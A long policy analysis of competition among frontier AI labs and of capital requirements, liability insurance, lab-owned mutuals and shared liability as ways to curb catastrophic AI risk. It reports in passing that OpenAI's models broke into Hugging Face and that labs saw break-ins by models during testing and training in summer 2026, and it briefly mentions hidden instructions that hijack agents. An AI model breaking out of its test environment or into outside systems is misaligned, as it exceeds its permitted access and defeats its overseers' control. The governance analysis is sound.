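Their bosses soon went further. On September 6 Pachocki argued that no lab should keep scaling up at maximum speed, Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. The same day, OpenAI announced that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked. By September 11 Altman had raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Anthropic's chief executive,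 Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown that month, and Axios later reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had backed his call.

All of them wanted the others to slow down too. In a November 30 essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence and put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argued that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. A week later, The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) pointed out that the essay named no outside body to check compliance. Under Pachocki's proposed measure of progress, each lab would score its models on its own private code. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder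 of Anthropic, replied that the labs' scores could not be compared and favored outside evaluators.

Executives could have other motives for saying these things. A lab under criticism has an interest in blaming rivals for risks it wants to take anyway. Rules that slow everyone may also protect today's leaders from newcomers. Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's later proposal for legislation "regulatory capture". But four competing chief executives publicly agreed that the race is going too fast, which is at least what one would expect if each felt unable to slow down alone.

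Anthropic's statements to investors are more revealing, because a company can be sued for misleading them. In a close reading of its prospectus, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but that it considers the rest of its proposals for pacing AI useless unless the whole industry joins. Mowshowitz also finds that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The July letter asked governments to help control this same process. Warnings about competition are partly routine legal protection, but this one describes what Anthropic intends to do and why.

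OpenAI has also let evaluators in. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organizations. Both labs have acted alone on this measure, which doesn't delay any release by itself. The step they mostly want to take together is slowing down, which would put them at risk of losing customers.

### Restraint that cost something

Frontier labs have sometimes slowed down on their own. In August 2026, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, a pause that Altman and Brockman later said came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next frontier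 model by six weeks and said no incident had prompted the decision.

These decisions are evidence that labs sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage for safety. But the pauses were brief, and only the companies know how much they lost by pausing. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Pausing a large training run during such a shortage may have freed chips for paying customers. Both labs also publicized their pauses while arguing for industry-wide rules, when looking responsible helped them.

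OpenAI's handling of Astra shows both restraint and commercial urgency. In its 2025 framework, the company said it expected to update the document before any model reached "Critical", its highest danger level. On August 18 it said that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity and that it was rewriting the framework. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed the rating and described the stronger safeguards it would require for release. Customers were using the model by September 11. OpenAI paused work on Astra and added monitoring, which a lab that cared only about speed would not have done, but under less pressure it might have taken more than a few weeks.

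Labs have also withheld models or restricted access to them. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, when it had no product to sell and few competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic gave up revenue from everyone else, at least for a while. But a powerful model is expensive to run, and a lab with too few chips might have limited access anyway. Anthropic could also still charge the selected organizations, and the publicity probably helped it.

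Anthropic's delay in releasing its first model is the clearest case of a lab losing an opportunity through caution. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by spring 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and by one widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users within two months. Anthropic released Claude the following March and has never caught up with ChatGPT among consumers. An earlier launch might have failed, since Anthropic was a small company with much less computing power than OpenAI. The delay did not ruin Anthropic, which began trading in November 2026 at a valuation well above OpenAI's in March.

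### Did careless labs gain customers?

The available sales figures do not show that careful labs generally lose market share. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated in July 2025 that Anthropic's share of business spending on access to language models had grown from 12 percent in 2023 to 32 percent, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50 to 25 percent. Anthropic promoted itself as the safety-minded lab throughout that period. A company that gives an AI agent access to its records has good reason to prefer a cautious supplier.

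But Menlo attributed much of Anthropic's success to how well its models write code. And business customers who pay for safety are mostly paying for reliability and protection of their own data, not a lower chance of an epidemic. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact figures.

Events in the third quarter of 2026 seem to support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, yet within weeks demand for Astra exceeded what OpenAI could supply. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent over the quarter to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz calls disappointing by Anthropic's standards and a sign that it was struggling against OpenAI. But Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's trouble to unpopular models, customers' concerns about data retention and the quality of Astra. Anthropic was also disclosing break-ins of its own that summer,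 so this is not a comparison between a careful lab and a careless one.

A more public failure did not stop the Pentagon from buying from xAI in July 2025. Less than a week after xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X, the Pentagon announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon had presumably been negotiating for months, and it gave similar contracts to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI has not become the market leader, so a reputation for few restrictions is not enough to win most customers.

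Refusing a customer can have a more direct cost. Anthropic lost government business in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protection. But Claude also rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps the day after the dispute peaked. This is the best-documented case of a restriction moving customers between labs, and Anthropic both lost and gained customers. However, the restriction concerned how a government may use AI, which customers can have opinions about, and a shorter test for biological risks would attract no such attention.

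Share prices are not much more help. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day in February 2023, after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. Investors may have been punishing carelessness, but they were probably more worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, the loss gave Google's managers a reason to move faster. OpenAI has no public share price from which to measure a daily reaction to its breach, and Anthropic's shares began trading only in November. Even now, an ordinary 2 percent move in a $1.5 trillion company is $30 billion, so a fall caused by a modest safety failure would be hard to distinguish from normal daily movement.

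### What would isolate the effect

None of these figures isolates the effect of caution on market share. That would require a study like the one of state deposit insurance, which compared insured and uninsured banks in the same towns. The nearest equivalent for AI labs is to compare customers who are more affected by a lab's safeguard with those who are less affected.

Suppose a lab introduces a stricter filter on questions about viruses, which would affect biotechnology companies but not law firms. If the biotechnology companies moved 10 percent of their spending to other labs over the next three months while the law firms moved 2 percent, the filter probably cost the lab about 8 percent of its biotechnology business. Subtracting the law firms' 2 percent removes the effect of anything that influenced all customers, such as a rival's new model. Cloud companies that sell several labs' models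 already have the spending records for this comparison.

A second study could examine whether labs shorten safety tests when rivals release models. It would need the planned and actual length of each test, the date a lab first intended to release each model, and the dates of competitors' launches. A competitor's surprise launch is useful because it changes the pressure on a lab without changing how dangerous its unreleased model is. If planned tests of eight weeks regularly shrank to five after such launches, and did not shrink otherwise, competition would be the most likely cause. Researchers would also have to check whether the shorter tests found fewer problems, since automation could save three weeks without missing any. The labs have most of these records but have published very few.

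## What would a capital requirement for an AI lab look like?

Under a capital requirement, a frontier lab would have to keep a minimum amount of its owners' money available to cover losses, and the minimum would rise with the risk it took. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The model for a capital rule therefore has to come from banking, where capital covers losses, gives owners something to lose and slows the growth of risky business.

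### Which of these could a lab rule do?

A bank that funds $100 of loans with $92 of deposits and $8 of its owners' money can lose $8 on the loans before depositors are short. A catastrophe caused by an AI lab would instead create new debts to strangers it had harmed. Capital that the lab had already spent on chips would do little for them, since few people might want to rent the chips afterward. For victims to be paid, a capital requirement would have to make the lab hold cash or government bonds and give victims the first claim on them.

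A capital requirement would also have to bring in new money. The lab in the earlier example had $200 billion within creditors' reach and owed $441 billion on computing contracts, and its victims collected $139 billion from it after a trillion-dollar disaster. If the law had reserved $50 billion of that $200 billion for victims, they would have collected $152 billion, and suppliers would have lost the difference. If shareholders had instead put in another $50 billion for the reserve, victims would have collected about $187 billion, which is still more than $800 billion short of their losses.

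New money also affects the owners' behavior, because it gives them more to lose. The bank in the earlier example gambled when its owners had 5 at stake and played safe when they had 20. But moving $50 billion from a lab's ordinary account into a reserve leaves its owners with as much to lose as before.

A more realistic aim for a capital requirement is to slow risky growth. A bank that must hold $8 of capital for every $100 of corporate loans can expand its lending only as fast as it raises or earns capital. Holding capital also costs money. If a lab's shareholders want 15 percent a year and the reserve earns 5 percent, each dollar in the reserve costs the lab 10 cents a year. If riskier work required a larger reserve, the lab would pay for the risk immediately, whether or not a disaster ever happened.

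### Writing the rule

The law first has to define which companies it covers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such tests go out of date quickly. They give the example of OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, released in September 2024, which improved their answers by using more computing power on each question. The smaller model, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Lawyers could also argue over whether failed training runs count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies according to their yearly spending on AI research or computing, and they estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. A capital rule could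 use the same test and apply it to whole corporate groups, so that a wealthy parent company could not leave the risky work to a subsidiary with few assets.

Banks multiply each asset by a risk weight, but a lab has no loan book, so the weights could instead apply to its spending on computing, valued at a standard rental price. Revenue would be an easy substitute, but it would miss training and internal use, and a lab that cut its prices to win customers would need less capital. The weights could depend on whether the lab is training a model, using it internally, selling it to vetted customers or selling it to anyone. Internal work needs its own weights because the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests and training.

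The weights should reflect only danger to third parties. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements tend to be undesirable when the victims are the firm's own customers, who already take the risk into account when they buy. Estimating the weights would be much harder than choosing what to multiply them by.

Only assets that would keep their value in an AI catastrophe should count as capital. Cash and short-term government bonds would qualify if an outside custodian held them and no other creditor had a claim on them. Chips, the lab's own shares, stakes in other AI companies, and a promise of support from a cloud company that itself depends on AI would not qualify. Regulators loosened the definition of capital for weak savings and loans, and they should not do the same for weak labs.

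Quarterly checks, which are normal for banks, would be too slow for a lab, because its risk can jump on the day a model finishes training. Customers were using OpenAI's Astra within ten days of the company confirming its top danger rating. A lab should have to show that it has enough capital before it starts a large training run, uses a new model internally, releases it, or opens it to more customers.

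The penalties for falling below the requirement should be automatic, because regulators may delay if they have a choice, as they did with insolvent savings and loans. A lab that fell short could keep serving its existing customers but could not start larger training runs, widen access to a model, pay dividends or buy back shares. If it was still short after 90 days, it would have to restrict its riskiest model to vetted customers. A lab that fell short because it had just paid victims would need longer to refill the reserve, or the rule might bankrupt it before it had paid them all.

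### One lab under the rule

Suppose a lab spends $40 billion a year on computing and has a reserve of $20 billion. The illustrative weights in the table give the reserve required per dollar of computing.

| Activity | Computing per year | Weight | Reserve required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | $10 billion | 50% | $5 billion |
| Using the newest model internally | $5 billion | 100% | $5 billion |
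| Selling the newest model to vetted customers | $5 billion | 40% | $2 billion |
| Selling an older model to anyone | $20 billion | 10% | $2 billion |
| Total | $40 billion | | $14 billion |

The lab has $6 billion to spare. It now wants to sell its newest model to anyone, a deployment that carries a weight of 100 percent. It expects most customers to switch, and the new model to use $20 billion of computing a year and the older one $5 billion. The required reserve rises to $30.5 billion, and the lab cannot start selling the model until it raises another $10.5 billion.

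Better safeguards against misuse would reduce the new model's weight to 60 percent. The lab would then need $8 billion less in its reserve, which would save it $800 million a year at 10 cents per dollar. If the safeguards cost $500 million a year, the lab would install them even if its managers cared nothing about victims. Under a flat requirement of $20 billion, the lab would have no such financial reason to install them, because it would need the same reserve with or without the safeguards.

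However, the lab may earn more than $800 million by leaving the safeguards out. If the safeguards drove customers worth $2 billion in yearly profit to rivals, they would cost the lab $2.5 billion in all, and the lab would prefer to hold the larger reserve. For it to choose the safeguards, the weights would have to make a difference of $25 billion to its reserve instead of $8 billion. Fewer customers should leave if every lab faces the same weights, since fewer rivals would then offer a model without safeguards.

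### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance?

The law could also let a lab meet the requirement by buying liability insurance. Shavell's 2005 article compares this with a requirement that only the firm's own assets can satisfy. In its model, the state can observe people's assets, which are fixed, but not how careful they choose to be. A minimum asset requirement keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would also be the least careful. It does not make anyone else more careful, and it excludes some people whose activity is worth more than the harm it does.

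In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10 percent chance of doing harm of 100, however careful people are. It is worth 5 to most people and 15 to the rest. The expected harm is 10, so only those who gain 15 should take part. An asset requirement of 50 deters everyone who gains 5, because they would expect to pay at least 5 in damages. But it also shuts out people who would gain 15 and own less than 50. If the law instead required insurance for the full 100, anyone who could afford the premium of 10 could take part, and only those who gained 15 would want to.

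Insurance is always better in the model if insurers can see how careful their clients are. Someone with $100,000 who might do $1 million of harm saves only $100 in expected liability by reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, the same reduction would lower their premium by $500.

If insurers cannot see whether clients take precautions, asset requirements may work better than insurance requirements, because premiums no longer reward precautions and paying premiums leaves clients with less to lose. In another example, a precaution that costs 2.49 reduces the chance of doing harm of 100 from 15 to 10 percent. A person with assets of 50 takes it, because it reduces the damages they expect to pay by 2.50. If the law makes that person buy enough insurance to bring their assets and coverage to a total of 87, the premium leaves them with assets of about 46.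 The precaution now saves them only about 2.30, so they stop taking it.

Companies, unlike the people in this model, can raise more capital. Shavell cites a 1995 model by the economist Rohan Pitchford in which an asset requirement leads owners to invest more in their firm, which then takes more care. This strengthens the case for asset requirements for labs. Shavell agrees that the best requirement would then be higher, though still less than the full amount of the harm.

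Shavell assumes that care changes the probability of an accident. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume that it changes only the size of the harm. People then take either full care or none. They take full care only if their assets are at least

*h* + *x* / *p*

where *h* is the harm that would remain with full care, *x* is the cost of that care and *p* is the probability of an accident.

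Suppose a lab has a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, and containment costing $2 billion a year would reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion. The lab would pay for containment only if it had at least $700 billion to lose. With $600 billion at stake, it would expect to lose $6 billion a year without containment, but with containment it would spend $2 billion a year and still expect to lose $5 billion. If the same $2 billion halved the probability of catastrophe instead, the lab would need only $400 billion at stake to pay for it.

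The best asset requirement in Kim and Koh's model can therefore exceed the harm that a careful firm would cause, and it may be best to exclude every firm that is too poor to take full care. Whether asset requirements or insurance work better depends more on what each model assumes about insurance than on which aspect of an accident firms control. Trout emphasizes the latter, reading the two articles as giving conflicting advice and suggesting that asset requirements may be better when firms control an accident's probability and insurance better when they control its size. Kim and Koh find that allowing insurance is at least as good as requiring assets because insurance in their model never makes firms careless. It pays a fixed sum after an accident, so a firm that limits the damage keeps whatever is left over. Ordinary liability insurance pays only what the firm owes, so a fully insured lab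 would gain nothing from containment unless its insurer could check for it and lower the premium.

*Mandatory Residual Tort Liability Insurance and Compensation Reserves* (Seshimo, 2024) combines the two remedies by requiring insurance that pays only after victims have taken all of a company's assets. In this model, companies choose to raise enough capital to cover the largest liability they expect, so the state doesn't have to set the amount. Covering a trillion-dollar catastrophe would take more than ten times what Anthropic or SpaceX raised by going public.

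### Do labs already have enough to lose?

Banks get most of their money from depositors and other lenders, so a rule that raises capital from 5 to 10 percent of assets doubles what their owners can lose. But the leading AI labs have sold large amounts of shares, and their owners already have a great deal at stake. If a lab is worth $1.5 trillion, a new $50 billion reserve adds only about 3 percent to what its owners can lose.

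Trout doubts that having to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, would change how OpenAI and xAI behave. The possible rewards are far larger. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to go public.

Trout is probably right about a fixed reserve. At 10 cents per dollar, an $80 billion reserve would cost a lab $8 billion a year whether it tested its models for a week or six months. Flat deposit insurance premiums had the same flaw, since they didn't rise with a bank's risk. A reserve that rises with risk can influence a lab's decisions even if its total stake barely changes.

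In the first example, a lab with $100 billion to lose would not spend $2 billion a year to halve its risk of catastrophe, because doing so would save it only $500 million a year. If the measure also cut its required reserve by $15 billion, the lab would save another $1.5 billion a year and break even. A $45 billion cut would bring the lab's total savings to $5 billion a year, which is what the measure is worth to society. Containment, which was worth nothing to this lab, would pay for itself if it cut the reserve by $20 billion.

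These figures assume that each reserve dollar costs the lab 10 cents a year. The cost could be lower, because a large, safe reserve makes a company a less risky investment and its shareholders might accept a lower return. If the cost were only 2 cents, the reductions would have to be five times as large. A yearly fee based on risk would avoid this uncertainty, but the money would be available to victims only if the government saved it.

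The objection also treats a high share price as if it were reliable capital. If a lab fell behind and its share price collapsed, it would still have its cash reserve. Computing contracts that a lab cannot cancel work much like loans, so a capital rule should count at least part of them as debt.

The objection is weakest for small labs. A $5 billion reserve would give the owners of a $15 billion lab much more to lose, but the lab might be unable to raise the money. The rule could then protect the largest labs from competition, which is the problem Shavell warns about.

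### Buffers that are not money

A lab with plenty of cash can meet a capital requirement without changing anything else. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes three measurements in place of capital ratios: Effective Compute-at-Risk, Cumulative Red-Team Hours and an Alignment Robustness Score. Red-teaming means attacking a model to discover how it can fail, and alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. A lab that increased its models' capabilities faster would automatically have to apply stronger safeguards, much as a bank needs more capital when it adds risky assets. The proposal covers models that labs use internally for research, testing and production, which a rule that applied only at release would not cover.

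A simple version might require 100 hours of red-teaming for every $10 million of computing at risk. A lab that went from $1 billion to $3 billion would need 30,000 hours instead of 10,000. If it had done only 12,000, it would have to wait, find more testers or use less computing. The rule could also require extra hours for models with low robustness scores.

Such a buffer would not compensate victims or give owners more to lose. But it would slow risky growth, and good testing would make the models safer, which money in a reserve does not do by itself. Hours measure only effort, so a lab could fill them with easy tests or use automated testers to complete thousands of hours overnight. A robustness score would better reflect how safe the models are, but it would be harder to measure.

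The proposal also deals with risks that build up across the industry. Labs would report dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would alert specialists who could prepare defenses. If four labs relied on the same flawed safety method, each might pass its own review even though a single discovery could defeat the safeguards at all four. Basel III, the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, lets regulators raise capital requirements for all banks when lending grows unusually fast. An AI version could require every lab to do more testing when the industry was scaling up quickly.

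### Waiting periods and bans

Lawmakers could also restrict risky conduct directly. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the labs, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. The speed limit would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei also wants the law to let a release be delayed or blocked when the risk is serious, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. In September, Karpf had already questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

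A mandatory waiting period would control release timing better than a reserve. If reaching the market three months early were worth $4 billion to a lab, a temporary reserve would have to be $160 billion to cancel the advantage, because holding each dollar in reserve for three months would cost only 2.5 cents. A waiting period would bind rich and poor labs alike. Rivals would have to wait too, so a lab would lose few customers by complying, except perhaps to foreign labs that the law did not reach.

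But a fixed wait does not reward safety, because a lab with excellent safeguards would wait as long as a careless one, and either could waste the time. Lawmakers would also have to define "much stronger", and a lab might divide one large improvement into several small ones to avoid the wait. A reserve requirement is better suited to lasting differences between labs, such as how well they guard a model after its release.

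Bans with a fixed threshold have a similar problem, because they give a lab a strong reason to argue an estimate just above the threshold down to just below it. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October would have blocked models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A reserve requirement that rose gradually would make the difference between estimates of $1.1 billion and $900 million matter less. It could not fully replace a ban, since some risks are too large for any lab to take, however much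 capital it has.

Victims would still depend on liability law for compensation. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that regulation should add to existing liability and that labs should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. Under that standard, a careful lab would owe victims nothing after a catastrophe, so they would receive nothing from its reserve. A capital rule meant to compensate victims would therefore have to come with strict liability.

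## Would compulsory insurance or pooled liability do better?

A capital requirement makes each lab rely on its own money. Insurance and pooled liability add money from others, who then have a reason to check how careful the lab is. But a lab may become less careful once others share its losses. The table compares five proposals for frontier labs.

| Scheme | Who pays the victims | When the labs pay | What a more careful lab gains |
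|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance mandate | An insurer, up to the policy's limit | In yearly premiums | A lower premium |
| Mutual insurer | An insurer that the labs own | In yearly premiums, with extra calls for money if claims exceed them | A lower premium and a share of any surplus |
| Shared residual liability | The responsible lab, then its rivals | After a catastrophe | A smaller share of its rivals' unpaid damages |
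| Government indemnity | The state | In a fee before each large training run | A lower fee |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | In yearly interest | A lower surcharge on the interest |

### When can insurance make firms safer?

Insurers sometimes act like regulators. American car insurers founded a safety institute in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted on car safety, and the institute later lobbied for airbags. Trout, Dattani and Kvist offer this as a model for AI in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* uses the same example to argue for compulsory liability insurance. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a developer, whereas a private body that only certifies developers does not.

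Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist have a commercial interest in the idea. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and develops standards and audits for it, and Trout works there. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) includes a note that the underlying research predates Trout's job and that the company did not fund it.

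Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. Suppose a chemical plant would cause 100 units of expected harm a year if it bore all its own risks. Because it is judgment-proof, it takes less care and causes 150. Insurance makes it more careless still, which raises the harm to 170, but the insurer's inspections then bring it down to 130, 20 less than without insurance. If the plant had already been taking the right amount of care, insurance could only have made things worse or left them the same.

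Insurance can therefore help most where firms take far too little care, as Trout thinks they do with catastrophes that hurt strangers. Whether insurers get firms to take more care depends on the insurers' own incentives. An insurer that covers thousands of small accidents can set a rough price and adjust it as claims come in, but one that could lose $2 billion in a day has to study the risk beforehand. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

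Competition can discourage insurers from paying for clients' safety improvements, because a rival can then offer the safer client a lower premium. A single insurer keeps more of the benefit. Liability insurers can also save money by helping clients win lawsuits instead of preventing accidents. Trout therefore favors strict liability, which leaves less to dispute in court.

### An insurance mandate

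Under a mandate, a lab could not operate without liability insurance. Trout compares a version likely to achieve little with one that might work.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few labs at the frontier |
| What it covers | Mostly everyday accidents | Specified catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
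| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for risks such as biological weapons or infrastructure failure |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the lab's own subsidiary | Only a highly rated insurer that is not the lab's own subsidiary |

Trout expects the broad mandate to attract several insurers, which would compete for business, exclude catastrophes and learn about the other risks only as claims came in. The largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, so no outsider would have money at stake in their safety. Under the narrow mandate, an insurer would have to study the risks that existing policies mostly exclude.

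Finding that insurer is difficult. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer up to several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. The market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. Trout therefore proposes encouraging the labs to form a mutual, and threatening to make insurance companies cover the risk jointly if the labs do not.

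Even the narrow mandate would do little for victims of the largest disasters, since $2 billion is only 0.2 percent of a trillion-dollar loss.

Discounts on the premium would also make little difference to a large lab. If the premium were 10 percent of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, and a lab that halved its risk and its premium would save $100 million. The precaution in the first example cost $2 billion a year and reduced the lab's own expected loss by $500 million, so even with the discount, the lab would be $1.4 billion a year worse off for taking it. The insurer's power would come mainly from its ability to refuse cover. A lab without cover would have to stop work, so the mandate would in practice turn the insurer into a licensing authority.

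Competition among insurers could weaken that authority. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, law professors whose criticisms Trout discusses, point out that insurers sometimes underprice risks to win market share. Suppose the lab has a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that would use up its $2 billion of cover. The insurer's expected cost is $20 million a year. A rival that charges $10 million would win the business and probably go a decade without a claim, and its underwriters might have changed jobs before one came.

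A lab would have little reason to avoid such an insurer. Most companies want an insurer that can pay because they would otherwise have to pay the claims themselves, but a trillion-dollar judgment would ruin the lab whether or not its insurer contributed $2 billion. The lab is in much the same position as an insured depositor choosing a bank, and the cheapest insurer would win business just as the riskiest savings and loans did.

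European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with 99.5 percent probability. However, a catastrophe with a yearly chance of one in 500 could bankrupt an insurer that met this standard. Trout's requirement of a high credit rating would help, and so would having only one insurer, since nobody could underbid it.

Insurers might also withdraw after the first disaster. The September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism or charged far more to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. If that happened under an AI mandate, labs that had caused no harm might have to shut down, and the government would be under pressure to back the insurers. Congress's terrorism insurance program charges insurers nothing in advance, and Trout cites evidence that the program makes insurers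 less careful.

### The record of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity researcher, make the most direct challenge to regulation by insurance. In a 2025 paper on the limits of regulating AI safety through liability and insurance, they argued that cyber insurers had struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones. Premiums depended heavily on a company's size and industry, which a client cannot change by improving its security. They expect AI insurers to have the same trouble because the technology is new and changes quickly.

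They also found that insurance could make clients less safe. After a data breach, insurers often provide lawyers, who want to limit the damaging evidence that reaches court. The lawyers may therefore discourage a full written account of what went wrong, which makes it harder for the client and everyone else to prevent the next breach.

Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price each lab's risk but replies that they have other tools. Cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, and AI insurers could similarly require defenses against hidden instructions that hijack an agent. Even a crude premium based on the scale of a lab's operations would discourage the lab from expanding too fast.

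Trout also points out that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, the year of the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims. That is good evidence they priced their total exposure cautiously, but it does not show that their clients became safer. Insurers can also stay profitable by excluding the worst disasters, as most cyber policies still do.

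The evidence from cyber insurance is strongest against a broad, shallow mandate, since cyber insurers have many clients and mostly sell small policies. Under a narrow mandate, one insurer would study a handful of labs. But its inspectors would still have to judge the labs' safeguards against criminals who change their methods, and Trout concedes that insurers find losses caused by such criminals especially hard to prevent.

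### A mutual insurer owned by the labs

In a mutual, the policyholders own the insurer, elect its board and get back any surplus. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes one for frontier labs. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have labs review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. The paper argues that lawsuits are a poor way to learn what went wrong, because most end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations.

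A mutual would have some advantages over an ordinary insurer. Most people who understand frontier models work for the labs, and Trout suggests that labs could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done for their safety body. Labs would also have less reason to resent spending on prevention, because they would share the savings. Trout finds that mutuals account for nearly all of the best-known cases in which insurers made an industry safer.

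In a mutual insurer, a more careful lab would pay a lower premium and could demand that its rivals meet the same standard. A shared standard would address the fear of losing customers to a less cautious competitor, which a premium alone does not. If all five members of a mutual had to run the same eight-week test, none would gain by cutting it to five weeks. The mandate would need to exempt the mutual from antitrust law, since competitors who agree to delay their products could otherwise face prosecution.

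However, the labs might not police each other very strictly. If five labs shared a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay $400 million, a small sum for a company worth $1.5 trillion. A board of competitors might agree to overlook one another's shortcuts, or the leading labs might write standards that smaller labs could not afford to meet.

Negligence law would give the members of a mutual another reason to keep standards low. Because courts consider industry practice when judging negligence, Trout warns that a monopoly insurer might avoid safety research that would raise the standard for all its clients. A mutual covering the whole frontier would have the same incentive, so the case for one depends heavily on strict liability.

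A lab that the mutual turned away might look for a more lenient insurer. America's first fire insurance mutual, which Benjamin Franklin helped found in Philadelphia in 1752, later stopped insuring houses with trees in front of them because the trees got in firefighters' way. Some owners of such houses formed their own mutual in 1784. An AI law would have to set minimum standards for all insurers so that a rejected lab couldn't find more lenient terms elsewhere.

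Competing companies can run a successful mutual insurer. Shipowners have insured one another's liabilities through mutual clubs since the nineteenth century, and these clubs now cover about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. But the clubs insure thousands of ships and can learn from a steady flow of claims. A mutual insurer for AI labs would have only a few members, and if they all relied on the same flawed safety method, they might all have claims at once.

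### Making rivals pay

Friedman's shared residual liability would make rival labs pay the damages that a failed lab could not. It is modeled on US state guaranty associations, in which surviving insurers help pay the claims of a bankrupt one. No lab would pay anything until a catastrophe happened and a court found a lab liable. The other labs would then split the unpaid damages using a formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue.

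In the trillion-dollar example, victims were left with $860 billion of losses. If four rivals split that equally, each would owe $215 billion, which is more than a lab with Anthropic's finances could pay. One lab's mistake could then bankrupt the whole industry, including its most careful members, and the government would probably not let that happen. A cap of $75 billion per rival would be more credible, and would raise another $300 billion for victims but leave them $560 billion short.

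The scheme would not directly make the lab that causes the harm more careful. Under Friedman's preferred trigger, rivals would pay only after that lab had spent everything it had, so it would lose the same amount as it does now. In the two-lab race, skipping the precaution would stay just as profitable, because the extra cost would fall on the rival.

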